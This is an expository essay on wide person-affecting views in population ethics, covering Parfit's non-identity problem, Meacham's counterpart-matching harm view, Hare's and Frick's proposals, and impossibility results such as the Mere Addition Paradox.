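# Wide person-affecting views in population ethics and debates over digital minds

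## The non-identity problem and what a wide view must do

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. We ordinarily judge an act by how it affects a given set of people, but this approach fails when the act also determines who will exist. Wide person-affecting views are one family of revisions to it. They retain the idea that welfare matters because it is good or bad for someone, but on these views we should judge a choice by how well it goes for whoever would exist, even when different people would exist under each option. Some revision seems necessary because of a puzzle that the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, called the non-identity problem.

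Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, later illustrated the puzzle with a simple case. A woman called Clare can conceive a child now, who will have a disease that kills at the age of forty, or wait two months and conceive a child who will not have the disease and will live to eighty. Most people think she ought to wait. The natural explanation, that conceiving now would be worse for her child, is false, because a child conceived two months later would come from a different egg and sperm and would be a different person. The child Clare conceives now would have forty years well worth living, and would never have existed if she had waited.

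The explanation is true if "her child" means whichever child Clare ends up with, but then it is not about any particular person. In the 1984 book, Parfit compares this to a general who is always on the winning side because he defects whenever he is about to lose. The description is true of him, but he has shown no military skill.

Two other cases help locate the problem. Ruth is already pregnant, and a painless treatment would let her child live to eighty instead of forty. Refusing it would be worse for that child, so we need no new theory to explain why refusing is wrong. Sarah has no such choice, because any child she conceives will live to forty. She and her husband badly want a child, and there is none they could adopt. Most people think Sarah may conceive.

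Sarah's case also undermines the view, held by many writers, that Clare wrongs her child without making the child worse off, perhaps by violating a right to a decent start. Clare does to her child exactly what Sarah does to hers. If Sarah's act is permissible, the wrongness of Clare's cannot lie in how she treats the child she has. It must have to do with the other child she could have had. This argument is hard to answer, but it depends on the disadvantage being fairly mild. Parfit allows that if the condition were much graver, so that it was doubtful whether the life was worth living, an appeal to harm or rights might count against Sarah too.

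The same problem arises for large-scale policy choices that have nothing to do with pregnancy. Suppose a large community picks the cheaper of two energy policies, and the extra warming brings floods, droughts and heat waves that kill many people some centuries later. The choice of policy also changes the details of daily life, including who meets whom and when they conceive. Parfit asks how many people could truly say they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. After three centuries, he supposes, no one alive under one policy would have existed under the other. The cheaper policy is therefore worse for none of its victims, including those it kills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* applies the same reasoning to serious climate action taken for the sake of future people, which will probably make no particular future person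 better off but will instead bring other, better-off people into existence.

### Narrow principles

Two claims that Parfit calls the strong narrow principles turn these facts into a problem. The first is that an outcome cannot be worse than another if it would be worse for no one, and the second is that an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one. Together they imply that Clare may do as she likes and that there is no objection to the cheap energy policy on behalf of the people it kills. They also imply that if everyone now alive chose a thousand-year life that left them sterile, and human history then ended, the outcome would be no worse and nobody would have done wrong.

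David Boonin, in a 2014 book on the problem, grants that such choices make things go worse but, as Parfit reads him, holds that they are still not wrong. On this view, well-off people do not act wrongly when they keep a small sum that would have saved a distant child's life, and Clare is in a similar position. Parfit responds by supposing that waiting is no burden to Clare, violates nobody's rights and has no other moral flaw. In that case, how much morality can demand of people is irrelevant, and choosing the much worse outcome still looks wrong.

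A more modest narrow principle is that an outcome is *in one way* worse if it is worse for people. Parfit tests it with three outcomes. In the first, Mary lives to seventy and Kate to fifty. In the second, Mary never exists, Kate lives to sixty, and Ruth lives to twenty-five. In the third, only Ruth and a fourth person, Jill, exist, and they live to thirty and ten. Under this principle, each step from the first outcome to the third is an improvement, because Kate gains ten years and then Ruth gains five. Mary's seventy years don't count, since she exists in only one of the outcomes. Yet the two lives in the first outcome total 120 years, and the two in the third total forty. Parfit calls this decisive, and it is decisive against anyone who relies on the modest principle alone. Someone who also holds other principles can say that Kate's ten extra years are a real consideration, but that the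 other facts outweigh it.

### Can existing be good for someone?

Parfit's first response, in 1984, was an impersonal principle: if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life. This principle implies the right answer in Clare's case, but it does not apply when the numbers differ. Many people also think that the part of morality about well-being ought to be explained by what is good or bad for people. To explain Clare's case in that way, we need to be able to say that coming into existence can be good for a person.

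There is a short argument that nobody can benefit from coming to exist. To benefit someone is to make things go better for them than they otherwise would have gone. If a person had never existed, that would not have been worse for them, because there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. So existing is never better for a person than not existing.

Parfit accepts that never existing would not have been worse for a person, but he rejects the claim that a benefit must make someone better off than they would otherwise have been. He points out that friendship is good for the person who has it, and that its goodness does not consist in friendlessness being worse. Likewise, a life full of such things is good for whoever lives it, whatever the alternative was. Here he follows the American philosopher Jeff McMahan and borrows his term "existential benefit" for the good a person receives by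 coming to exist with a life worth living. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan says that causing someone to exist can be *good* for them but cannot be *better* for them.

The best support for this comes from bad lives. Suppose Sam will either suffer for fifty years or never exist. It would plainly be worse if he existed, and the obvious reason is that his life would be bad for him. If all harms were comparative, we could not give that reason, because if Sam had never existed, there would have been no one to be better off. But if a wretched life can be bad for someone without any comparison, it is awkward to deny that a happy life can be good for someone in the same way.

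Parfit had also argued earlier that if saving a person's life just after it began benefits them, it is odd to deny that they benefited from its beginning. But in 1984 he concluded only that one could defensibly either accept or reject such benefits.

Critics can still keep the comparative account of benefit and say that Sam's life makes the outcome worse for an impersonal reason, because it adds suffering to the world. Parfit replies that we do not *need* an impersonal principle here, but that does not show that there isn't one.

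Parfit's opponents can also accept that a good life is good for the person living it but deny that this gives anyone a reason to create that life. A miserable child has a complaint against whoever created it, but if a happy child is never created, no one exists to complain. Parfit takes this argument seriously. He answers that people with good lives have reason to be grateful, and that avoiding complaints may matter more than earning gratitude, but only to some degree. He wrote that he would return to the claim that no act is wrong unless it wrongs someone, but he never did. That claim is a problem for his opponents, however, because it implies that Clare did nothing wrong if her child has no complaint.

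Philosophers also disagree about how much weight existential benefits have. On what Parfit calls a two-tier view, they count for less than ordinary benefits, so Clare's choice is wrong, but less seriously wrong than Ruth's refusal. McMahan thinks that reasons to avoid what is worse for someone are sometimes stronger than reasons based on existential benefits. Parfit thinks the distinction makes no moral difference.

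Other philosophers dispute the short argument, which Parfit does not challenge. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Better to be than not to be?*, argue that existing can be better for a person than not existing, and that this does not imply that never existing would have been worse for them. Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, respond to the argument that such comparisons must fail because merely possible people do not exist. They reply that this argument proves too much, since it would also imply that no world is better than any other for anyone. If they are right, Parfit conceded more than he needed to.

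### Two things called "wide"

Parfit's wide principle relies on the idea of existential benefits. It holds that one of two outcomes is in one way worse if it benefits people less than the other outcome would have benefited the people in it. When the same people exist in both outcomes, this agrees with the modest narrow principle. When different people exist, it gives the verdict on Clare that had seemed unavailable. The outcome is in one way worse because her child receives forty years of life, and the other child would have received eighty.

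But writers also use "wide" for a deontic claim, meaning one about which acts are permissible, and the two senses are easy to confuse. On the deontic wide view, we need not create anyone, but if we choose between creating a worse-off and a better-off person, we must create the better-off one. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (Thornley 2024) uses a case in which we can create Amy, with a lifetime welfare of 1, or a different person, Bobby, with a welfare of 100. Zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, so Amy's life is just worth living. Adding the option of creating nobody shows where the views differ. In the table, all else is equal.

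| Options | Narrow view | Deontic wide view | Parfit's wide principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy at 1, or Bobby at 100 | Either is permissible | Only Bobby is permissible | Bobby's existence is in one way better |
| Amy at 1, or no one | Either is permissible | Either is permissible | Amy's existence is in one way slightly better |
| Bobby at 100, or no one | Either is permissible | Either is permissible | Bobby's existence is in one way much better |

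Clare is choosing in the top row. Sarah is in the middle one.

Thornley defines person-affecting views as those on which, other things equal, we are permitted but not required to create people with good lives. He lists Parfit's 2017 paper among the wide ones, alongside work by Caspar Hare, Christopher Meacham and Johann Frick. All four condemn choosing Amy over Bobby, but Parfit's view does not fit Thornley's definition. His principle is not neutral about adding good lives, and he uses it to argue that ending human history would be very much worse, and wrong. A claim about outcomes does not by itself create a duty, so someone could combine his principle with a permission to have no children. But Parfit also holds that it is wrong to make things go much worse when some alternative is worse for nobody and has no other moral flaw. This rules out neutrality when we could create either Bobby or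 no one without burdening anybody.

An objection to treating extra happy people as an improvement applies to Parfit's principle but not to the deontic view. The deontic view instead has trouble combining its permission with its requirement, for example when the chances to create Amy and Bobby come one after the other.

Thornley cites eight philosophers who accept the narrow verdict on the top row, that creating the person with the barely good life is permissible. A wide view therefore needs support from more than that single case.

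### The tests

Parfit ended his 1984 discussion with four requirements for Theory X, the theory of beneficence he had sought but not found. Among other things, it must solve the non-identity problem, whether or not the outcomes being compared contain the same number of people. It must also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that some huge population of lives barely worth living is better than a large population of excellent lives. Ranking populations by total welfare leads to this conclusion because small amounts of welfare can add up to a larger total, just as enough bottles holding one drop each can contain more milk than a smaller number of full ones.

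The Absurd Conclusion concerns an enormous population in which nearly everyone has a superb life, but one person in ten billion has a life not worth living. On this conclusion, it would be very bad if all these people lived in a single century, but very good if the same people, with the same lives, were spread over many centuries. Parfit reached it from a theory that limited the value of extra good lives within any period but set no limit on the badness of suffering.

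The last requirement is to solve the Mere Addition Paradox. The paradox starts with a population whose lives are all excellent. Adding an equal number of people elsewhere, whose lives are worse but worth living and who affect nobody, does not seem to make things worse. Then making everyone equally well off, so that the worse-off gain more than the better-off lose, seems to make things better. It follows that the resulting population is not worse than the original, but most people think it is, so one of these three judgments must be rejected.

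Many people also want a wide view to respect the procreation asymmetry. As Pummer states it in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, the happiness a person would have does not oblige anyone to create them, but the misery a person would have does oblige us not to. Parfit discussed the asymmetry as an aim that many people have, but left it off his final list of four aims. His wide principle is hard to reconcile with it, because existential benefits and existential harms are symmetrical.

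The deontic wide view includes a permission to create no one, but it must then explain why Bobby's welfare of 100 counts so heavily against creating Amy if it gives us no reason to create him. *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized* (Aaron 2022) examines attempts to reconcile these claims by analogy with promises, which we have no reason to make merely because we would keep them.

In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham claims to pass all four of Parfit's tests with a view that matches each person in one outcome to a counterpart in the other. Parfit had tried wide principles in 1984 and given them up. Ranking outcomes by the total benefit people receive led to the Repugnant Conclusion. Ranking them by the average benefit avoided it, but implied that people in a hell should have children with dreadful lives, so long as those lives were slightly less dreadful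 than the rest.

By 2017 Parfit thought he had given up too soon. He wrote that one cannot dismiss a strong argument merely because its conclusion is implausible, and that he should have combined the total benefit with the benefit to each person. He submitted the draft on 1 January 2017 and died early the next morning. The text had no conclusion and ended with the word "unfinished". McMahan edited it for publication in consultation with the philosopher Larry Temkin. Parfit concedes in the closing paragraph that his principle might still serve as a premise in a longer argument for the Repugnant Conclusion.

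## Formulating a wide principle: Parfit, Meacham, Hare and Frick

To turn the verdict on Clare into a general principle, we have to answer three questions. First, is an effect on a person the good in their life taken by itself, or only the difference between that life and some alternative? Second, should we match the people in one outcome with people in the other, and if so, by what rule? Third, how should we add up the effects when an outcome contains many people? Philosophers who agree about Clare answer these questions very differently, and their views imply different verdicts once a choice involves more than two possible children.

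### Counting lives without matching them

Parfit accepts existential benefits, so his 2017 principle can compare outcomes by how good each is for the people in it, without any matching. He shows the advantage of this with three outcomes, each containing two of three possible people. The numbers are years of life, and every extra year is an equal benefit.

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
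| A | 60 | 80 | never exists |
| B | 80 | never exists | 60 |
| C | never exists | 60 | 80 |

On the modest narrow principle, only people who exist in both outcomes affect the comparison. Tom is the only person in both A and B, and he lives twenty years longer in B, so A is worse than B. Harry is the only person in both B and C, and he does better in C, so B is worse than C. Dick is the only person in both C and A, and he does better in A, so C is worse than A, which makes the ranking circular.

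Parfit allows that each of three outcomes could be worse than one of the others if "worse than" works like "always loses to", since each of three football teams might always lose to one of the others. But then a series of changes, each for the better, could leave the world worse than at the start, and it would be very unclear which changes we had reason to make.

The two-tier view, on which existential benefits count for less than ordinary ones, leads to the same circle. Moving from A to B gives Tom twenty more years. It also replaces Dick's eighty years with Harry's sixty, a net loss of twenty years of existential benefit. If ordinary benefits count for more, B is better than A, and the same reasoning makes C better than B and A better than C. So anyone who gives existential benefits even slightly less weight has to explain the circle away.

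The outcomes tie on the wide principle because each contains one life of eighty years and one of sixty, and it makes no difference who lives them.

### Benefits to each and benefits to all

The tie was easy to reach because each outcome had the same number of people. When the numbers differ, "benefiting people more" can mean two things, and Parfit gives each its own principle. On the Wide Collective Principle, an outcome is in one way better if it gives people a greater total of benefits. On the Wide Individual Principle, it is in one way better if it benefits each person more. The Wide Dual Principle combines the two, so an outcome can be better in one way and worse in the other.

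Some comparisons are then simple. An outcome with one person at level 100 is better than one with ten people at level 10, because the totals are equal but the single person gets more than each of the ten. Doubling the number of people at level 100 is also an improvement, because the total rises and nobody's share falls. Comparing some number of people at 100 with twice as many at 75 is harder, and Parfit leaves that case open.

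Parfit's main test is a choice between one million people at level 1,000 and one hundred billion people at level 1. The larger population has a hundred times more total benefit (one hundred billion compared with one billion), but each person in it receives a thousand times less. Parfit thinks we can plausibly believe that the loss to each person matters much more, which would make the smaller population better.

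Parfit gives no weights for the two parts, and this example does not determine them. If we simply compared the ratios, the population of a million would be better, because its benefit per person is a thousand times greater, while the larger population's total is only a hundred times greater. But if the larger population had ten trillion people, its total would be ten thousand times greater, and the barely good lives would be the better outcome. To prevent this, Parfit suggests a further belief, that no increase in the sum of benefits could outweigh great losses in the quality of people's lives if the benefits came in much worse lives. This belief, which the Dual Principle allows but does not imply, rules out the Repugnant Conclusion.

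Parfit also sets inequality aside, so he explains what it is to benefit each person more only for populations in which everyone is equally well off. The natural extension is to use the average, but the average can rise when a bad life is added. If a person at −20 is added to a world with one person at −100, the total falls from −100 to −120, which is 20 percent worse, while the average rises from −100 to −60, which is 40 percent better. If the benefit to each counts for more than the benefit to all, adding this miserable person improves the world. All of Parfit's examples of the Dual Principle involve lives worth living, and a complete version would need a different rule for lives below zero.

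### "Her child" as a description

We can also defend the verdict on Clare by returning to the natural explanation, that conceiving now would be worse for her child. Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, argues against moral actualism, the view that only an act's effects on actual people bear on whether it is right. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, shows the problem with actualism through a case in which we must create either J, who will live in agony for twenty-five years, or K, who will live in agony for fifty. On this view, if we create J, only J's interests count, and creating K would have been better for J. If we create K, we should have created J. So whatever we do is wrong, and the alternative would have been right. To get the obvious answer, that we should create J, we have to give weight to how things would have gone for someone who never exists.

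Hare proposes that we should sometimes ask how the person in your position would have fared, rather than how you would have fared, even if that person never comes to exist. In Clare's case, the position is being her child. Whoever holds it will live to forty if she conceives now and to eighty if she waits, so waiting is better for "her child", meaning whoever fits that description. Philosophers call this a *de dicto* reading, as opposed to a *de re* reading, which is about a particular individual.

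Parfit was criticizing exactly this reading when he made his comparison with the general who is always on the winning side. But Clare's position helps Hare in one respect, because before conception there is no particular child for her to care about. If she cares about her future child at all, she can only care about whoever it turns out to be.

The reading is less useful outside the family. It needs a description that someone fits in both outcomes and a reason to think that this description is the one that matters. "The people alive in three centuries" might fit five billion people under one energy policy and ten billion under another, and the description gives us no way to compare the groups. The reading also doesn't help with Sarah's choice between having a child and having none, because if she has none, nobody fits the relevant description.

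### Matching everyone

Meacham replaces descriptions with a formal rule that applies to populations of any size. His view consists of a definition of harm and a method of matching.

For each person who exists under an option, we find the highest welfare level that the person or their counterparts have under any available option, counting zero for any option where they have no counterpart. The harm to that person is this peak minus their welfare under the option being assessed. An option is permissible if and only if no other option has a smaller total harm, summed over everyone who exists under it. Suppose the same two people could both have welfare 10, or one could have 15 and the other 0. The total harm is 5 under the equal option, because the first person could have had 15, and 10 under the unequal option, because the second person could have had 10. The rule therefore requires the equal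 option, although it gives equality no weight of its own.

Meacham's view implies the procreation asymmetry because it assigns nonexistence a welfare of zero. If a person who would otherwise not exist would have a welfare of −5, they would be 5 below their peak, which counts against creating them. If their welfare would be 5, they would be at their peak, so creating them does no harm. Not creating them also does no harm, because the total harm of an option includes only harm to people who exist under that option.

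Without matching, this rule would allow Clare to conceive now, since her child would be at its peak. Meacham takes the idea of a counterpart from the American philosopher David Lewis. On Lewis's theory, "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if someone in another possible world who resembles Bob in the relevant ways is a plumber. Which resemblances are relevant depends on the conversation. Meacham does not want the wrongness of an act to depend on the conversation, so he fixes the matching with four conditions, in this order:

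1. Match each person with at most one person in the other outcome, and never match two people with the same person.
2. Match everyone who already exists with the person who has exactly the same history up to the time of the choice.
3. Match as many people as possible.
4. Among the matchings that meet the other conditions, use one that gives the option the least harm.

He calls a matching that meets all four conditions a saturating counterpart relation. The last condition matters when people can be matched in more than one way. Suppose one option contains a single person at 10, and the other contains two people, at 10 and 5. Matching the person at 5 with the single person in the first option would give the larger population a harm of 5. The condition instead requires us to match the two people at 10, because then there is no harm.

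Meacham applies the view to a case from Parfit's 1984 book. A fourteen-year-old girl can have a child now, who will have a hard life at level 5, or wait until she is twenty-one and have a different child at level 10. Her own level is 10 either way. Since she already exists, we match her with herself. That leaves one child under each option, and the third condition requires us to match them. The child she has now is 5 units worse off than its counterpart, so having it does 5 units of harm, while waiting does none, and she must therefore wait.

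The same method also applies to the Repugnant Conclusion. We can create either ten people at level 100 or a vast number of other people at level 1. We match the ten with ten people from the vast population, each of whom is then 99 below their peak of 100. The rest have no counterparts, so they are at their peak of 1. Creating the vast population therefore does 990 units of harm, however large it is, and creating the ten does none. Without matching, both options would be harmless and so permissible.

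The reasoning behind this result also has a drawback. If we replace the vast population with a billion people at level 99, creating them does 10 units of harm, while creating ten people at 100 still does none, so we must create the ten. The lives of the billion are excellent, so the objection to piling up drab lives doesn't explain why we should prefer ten people to a billion. The additional people count for nothing because they have no counterparts.

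### Is matching strangers still person-affecting?

The fourteen-year-old's two possible children may share only a mother, and the people in the two large populations may not share even that. It is odd to say that an option harms someone because a stranger would have been happier. Meacham replies that we can either say these people really are counterparts in moral contexts, or leave Lewis's theory unchanged and use a separate matching relation for ethics. He concedes that the second version may be only "person-affecting-ish", but thinks a view that solves Parfit's problems is interesting whatever we call it.

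That is a fair answer to a complaint about labels, but it is harder to say why the welfare of a matched stranger should matter to anyone. Meacham suggests we naturally pair people up when we compare populations, which would explain why Clare's choice seems worse for her child. But he also says we have to assess the matching rule and the moral theory together, partly by whether their verdicts are plausible, so the right answer about Clare is not independent support for the matching rule.

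The fourth condition is open to the same suspicion, because Meacham includes it mainly to ensure that different permitted matchings never lead to different verdicts. A defender could say that it pairs people with others at similar levels, so that two populations with the same pattern of welfare are equally good on his view. That gives the condition some independent appeal, but it doesn't explain why one stranger's happiness should count against creating another.

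Meacham considers a case from James Patten the strongest objection to the view. We can create nobody, two people at 5 and 10, or two people at 6 and 9. The view matches the person at 5 with the person at 6, and the person at 10 with the person at 9. One person in each pair is then 1 below their peak, so creating either pair does 1 unit of harm. Creating nobody does no harm and is therefore required, even though all four lives would be good. If any one of the three options were missing, both of the others would be permissible.

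The harm-minimising rule gives this verdict even with ordinary identity, but only when the same two people would exist either way. Matching extends the problem to futures that have nobody in common. Meacham replies that the verdict seems wrong only because we assume that an option permissible in each pairwise choice stays permissible when all three are available. He has reasons to reject that assumption, but rejecting it does not make it less strange that a difference of one unit between two good futures should make both impermissible.

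On Meacham's view, good lives also cannot offset bad ones. If a deity could add two people to a flourishing world, one as happy as we like and the other with a life just barely not worth living, Meacham says the deity should leave them both out. He no longer finds this counterintuitive once the case is free of distractions. In a footnote, however, he says that something like utilitarianism may well be correct.

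### Reasons that depend on someone existing

Frick (2020) argues in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* that philosophers have had trouble explaining both the asymmetry and the non-identity problem because they think of well-being as something to promote. If we should promote well-being, creating a happy person is one way to do so. Frick thinks instead that our reasons to give people good lives apply only if those people exist.

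He compares this with promising. Someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it, and someone who knows they would break a promise has a reason not to make it. But the fact that they would keep a promise gives them no reason to make it. Needs can work the same way. Lacking an oxygen mask is a reason not to climb Everest, but having one is not a reason to climb it.

Frick's dissertation supports this by arguing that people's well-being matters only because people matter, and that people matter because of properties nobody has without existing, such as being able to have reasons and choose ends. If a possible person never exists, that person is not happy, but there is no one whose moral status makes this a concern. So, he concludes, there was no reason to create them.

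The last step is open to doubt, because someone can accept that well-being matters for the sake of people without accepting that we have no reason to create them. We can agree that nobody is deprived in an empty world and still think that, if we had created a happy person, there would have been someone whose happiness mattered. Parfit's wide principle also rests on benefits to people, not on well-being as something valuable apart from them. *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick conflates two distinctions under the name "state-regarding reasons", one of which concerns reasons to bring valuable things into existence.

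Frick also has to explain why we should not create someone whose life is bound to be miserable. If I had a reason to make a child's life worth living only once I had created the child, that reason could not count against creating it. Frick therefore says that I have a reason to make it true that, if I create a child, its life is at least worth living. I can comply by giving the child such a life or by having no child. If such a life is impossible, I can comply only by having no child, so I have a reason not to create it. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, think this account is more plausible than earlier ones but criticise its explanation of the asymmetry.

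None of this yet counts against Clare, whose child will have a life well worth living. Frick adds a further principle, the Selection Requirement. In substance, if we are going to create one of several possible people, we have a reason to create the one whose life will go better. This principle and the conditional reason together give the deontic wide view, which rules out creating Amy at 1 when we could create Bobby at 100.

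The Selection Requirement does not follow from the idea that reasons depend on existence. If we create Amy, we have a conditional reason to make her life as good as it can be, and in the example the best she can have is a level of 1. Bobby will then never exist, so on this reasoning his missing happiness is no one's loss. If we create Bobby, we have a reason to make his life go well, but that reason depends on the choice we are trying to make.

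The comparison with promises does not fill the gap in Frick's argument. Suppose someone can promise to be at the station at noon and arrive on time, or promise to be there at eleven and arrive late. It makes sense to prefer the noon promise, which they will keep better. But if they can promise either to lend a friend an umbrella or to drive the friend to hospital, and would fully keep either promise, promise-keeping gives them no reason to make the bigger one. Frick needs Amy's life to meet a standard to a lower degree, as the late arrival does, but it could equally be like lending the umbrella, which fully keeps a small promise.

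He can still hold both principles, since they do not contradict each other and many people find each plausible. But then the non-identity verdict comes from an additional claim about comparing different people's lives. Aaron (2022) likewise argues that the proposed analogies fail to support a single theory of the asymmetry and non-identity. Aaron later proposed his own unified explanation in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (2023).

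The table compares the views when all else is equal.

| View | Amy at 1, or Bobby at 100 | One good life, or no one | One bad life, or no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide Dual Principle | Bobby's existence is better | The good life is better | The bad life is worse |
| Reading by description | Bobby, if the description that matters is "the person we create" | No verdict without a further principle | No verdict without a further principle |
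| Harm-minimising with matching | Only Bobby is permissible (harm of 99 against 0) | Either is permissible | Only creating no one is permissible |
| Conditional reasons with the Selection Requirement | We have a reason to choose Bobby | We have no reason to create the person merely because the life would be good | We have a reason to create no one |

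## Testing a wide principle: impossibility results and choices in sequence

Wide person-affecting views are easiest to defend when we choose only once, between two options. Most of the serious objections involve a third option or a second choice.

### The Mere Addition Paradox

Meacham states Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox with three small populations.

| Outcome | Ten people | Ten more people |
|---|---|---|
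| Small | 10 | never exist |
| Mixed | 10 | 5 |
| Even | 9 | 9 |

Most people find each pair fairly easy to judge. We may choose either Small or Mixed, because Mixed merely adds ten people whose lives are worth living. We must choose Even over Mixed, because total welfare is higher in Even (180 against 150) and everyone is equally well off. We must choose Small over Even. If Even's population were far larger and its lives barely worth living, this last comparison would be the one in the Repugnant Conclusion.

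Suppose we also accept that adding options never changes how two options compare. If two options are both permissible in one choice, then in every choice that includes them, either both are permissible or both are wrong. If one is permissible and the other is wrong in one choice, then the wrong one is also wrong in every other choice that includes both.

When all three populations are available, Mixed is wrong because it loses to Even. Small must then be wrong too, since Mixed and Small are either both permissible or both wrong. Even is wrong because it loses to Small. No option is left, so if something is always permissible, we have to give up either the rule or one of the verdicts. Meacham proves that softer verdicts don't help, because the contradiction remains if we must choose Mixed over Small, or if we may choose Even over Small.

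His own view gives up the rule but agrees with all three verdicts on the pairs. When all three populations are available, the first ten people have a peak of 10 and the second ten have a peak of 9. Choosing Small therefore does no harm, choosing Mixed does 40 units of harm (ten people are 4 below their peak), and choosing Even does 10 units (ten people are 1 below theirs). Only Small is permissible.

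Meacham regards this as a strength, since anyone who keeps all three verdicts must reject the rule. But someone more confident in the rule than in the verdicts can use the same argument to reject at least one verdict. Meacham also gives an example in which breaking the rule seems natural. If we can create either nobody or two people at welfare levels 5 and 10, both options seem fine. If we could also create two people at 10 and 20, creating the pair at 5 and 10 no longer seems acceptable.

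But in that example we may choose the new option, whereas in the paradox the availability of Even makes Mixed wrong although Even is itself wrong. Someone who wanted to choose Mixed could make it permissible by first removing the option of Even, which they were already forbidden to choose. This is the real problem with Meacham's solution, and his example doesn't make it any less serious.

One could try to save the rule by counting Small chosen from two options as a different outcome from Small chosen from three. Meacham accepts that the rule would then be empty, because the same outcome would never appear in two different choices. Other person-affecting theorists openly reject the rule. Roberts (2017), in *Is a person-affecting solution to the nonidentity problem impossible?*, argues that whether one outcome is worse than another can depend partly on a third.

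### Theorems about a fixed ranking

Arrhenius's impossibility theorems generalise this kind of conflict. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, explains that they concern population axiology, or theories of which populations are better in terms of welfare. The theorems derive contradictions from conditions that most people would be reluctant to give up. One of these is Dominance Addition, roughly the condition that adding people with good lives does not make things worse if it also benefits everyone who already exists. Views on which extra happy people are neutral tend to violate this condition, because the neutrality can extend to the benefits for existing people.

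Meacham thinks these theorems do not refute his view, although he still has to reject some of the intuitions behind them. The theorems assume that we can rank outcomes by value without knowing which other options are available, and they matter only if that ranking bears on what we ought to do. He denies that any ranking meets both conditions. Ranking outcomes by how much money they contain would give a fixed order, but it would have little bearing on our duties. Harm does determine our duties on his view, but a ranking by harm would change with the options.

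Parfit cannot reply in this way. Masny (2019) points out in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle* that the Dual Principle assumes a fixed, transitive ranking that does not depend on who lives which life. Parfit also needs such a ranking because one of his objections to narrow principles was that they rank outcomes in a circle.

Giving the average a fixed weight leads him to the Repugnant Conclusion, just as comparing ratios did. Suppose an outcome's value is its total welfare plus one billion times its average welfare. A million people at level 1,000 then score one billion for the total and one trillion for the average. A population at level 1 scores only one billion for the average, but each person adds 1 to the total, so it scores higher overall once it has more than a trillion people. A heavier weight on the average would raise the number needed, but with any fixed weight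 some number is enough.

Parfit's proposed escape is that no total makes up for great losses in quality. Masny tests it by supposing that a larger total can outweigh a tenfold fall in the benefit to each person, but never a greater fall. He compares a thousand people at level 100, a million at 10 and a billion at 1. Each step multiplies the total by a hundred and divides the benefit to each person by ten, so each step is an improvement. But the benefit to each person falls by a factor of a hundred from the first population to the last, so the last is worse than the first. This makes the ranking circular, which Parfit had set out to avoid.

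He could instead say that the benefit to each person always takes priority. Then one person at level 80 would be better than a million people at 79, which is hard to believe if a good life benefits whoever lives it.

Vagueness may make these impossibility results less troubling. Thomas argues that many impossibility theorems resemble the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to matter but removing enough plainly does. If it is vague how far quality can fall before no total makes up for it, we can doubt that every step in a long series is an improvement. But Thomas is not very hopeful about the theories this leaves, and he argues separately against a related view that Parfit defended in 2016. On that view, extra lives worth living never lose their value as their number grows, yet many excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones.

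Thomas compares a gamble with a sure outcome. The gamble will almost certainly produce a drab population, but has a tiny chance of producing an excellent one. The sure outcome has ten times as many drab lives. If the chance of the excellent population is small enough, the sure outcome seems better. If it is, there is a limit to how much more valuable the excellent population can be than the drab one, relative to the value of adding more drab lives. So if added drab lives never lose value as their number grows, a large enough drab population will be better than the excellent one.

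Masny thinks we should accept that the Dual Principle implies the Repugnant Conclusion, though in a less repugnant form. If we compare ratios, it takes more than a trillion people at level 1 to outweigh a million at level 1,000, whereas if only total welfare counts, slightly more than a billion would be enough. The difference is real, but Parfit's principle still fails one of his own tests, which was to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

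### Francis's argument for adding happy people

The philosopher Tomi Francis argues against the claim that adding happy people is neutral. Thornley sets out the argument in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, posted under the name EJT (2024).

| Outcome | One hundred existing people | Ten billion new people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | never exist |
| B | 41 | 41 |
| C | 40 | 100 |

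B is better than A, because everyone who already exists gains and the new people have good lives. C is better than B, because a hundred people lose one unit each while ten billion gain fifty-nine each. If "better than" is transitive, C is better than A. But the only difference between A and C is that C has ten billion more happy people, so adding them makes things better.

Parfit could welcome this argument, since his wide principle already implies its conclusion. Those who think adding happy people is neutral can reply that B is better than A only when C is unavailable. When C is available, they can say, choosing B harms the ten billion or treats them unjustly, because those people could have had 100.

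Thornley finds it hard to see any injustice, since in B the new people are exactly as well off as everyone else. The harm is also only a technical one. Suppose I could give a stranger nothing, £10 or £11. If I give £10, the stranger has less than they could have had, but I have not harmed them in any ordinary sense. He adds that it would be odd to respond to such a harm by choosing A, where the existing people are worse off and the ten billion never exist.

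Meacham's rule permits that response. If only A and B are available, A does 100 units of harm, because each existing person is 1 below their peak, and B does none, so we must choose B. When C becomes available, B does 590 billion units of harm, while A and C do 100 each. A is now permissible and B is wrong, although B is still better for everyone who exists in A. In the Mere Addition case, adding a third option made a permissible option wrong. Here it also makes a wrong option permissible, and I suspect fewer people will accept this.

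Michael St Jules, commenting on Thornley's post, offers a better explanation of why A might be permissible, based on an approach from the economist Partha Dasgupta. We first discard any option that is worse than another with the same people, which removes B. We then choose among the rest by what is best for the people who will exist whatever we do, and for them A and C are equally good. The idea is that anyone who arrived at B would want to move on to C, so we should not treat B as a possible final outcome.

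Thornley finds this more convincing as a reason to think we are *permitted* to choose A than as a reason to deny that B is better than A. I think he is right. Supporters of the deontic wide view can grant that C is better than A and still say that we need not bring about the best outcome. But if they accept Francis's steps, they can no longer justify that permission by saying that extra happy lives have no value.

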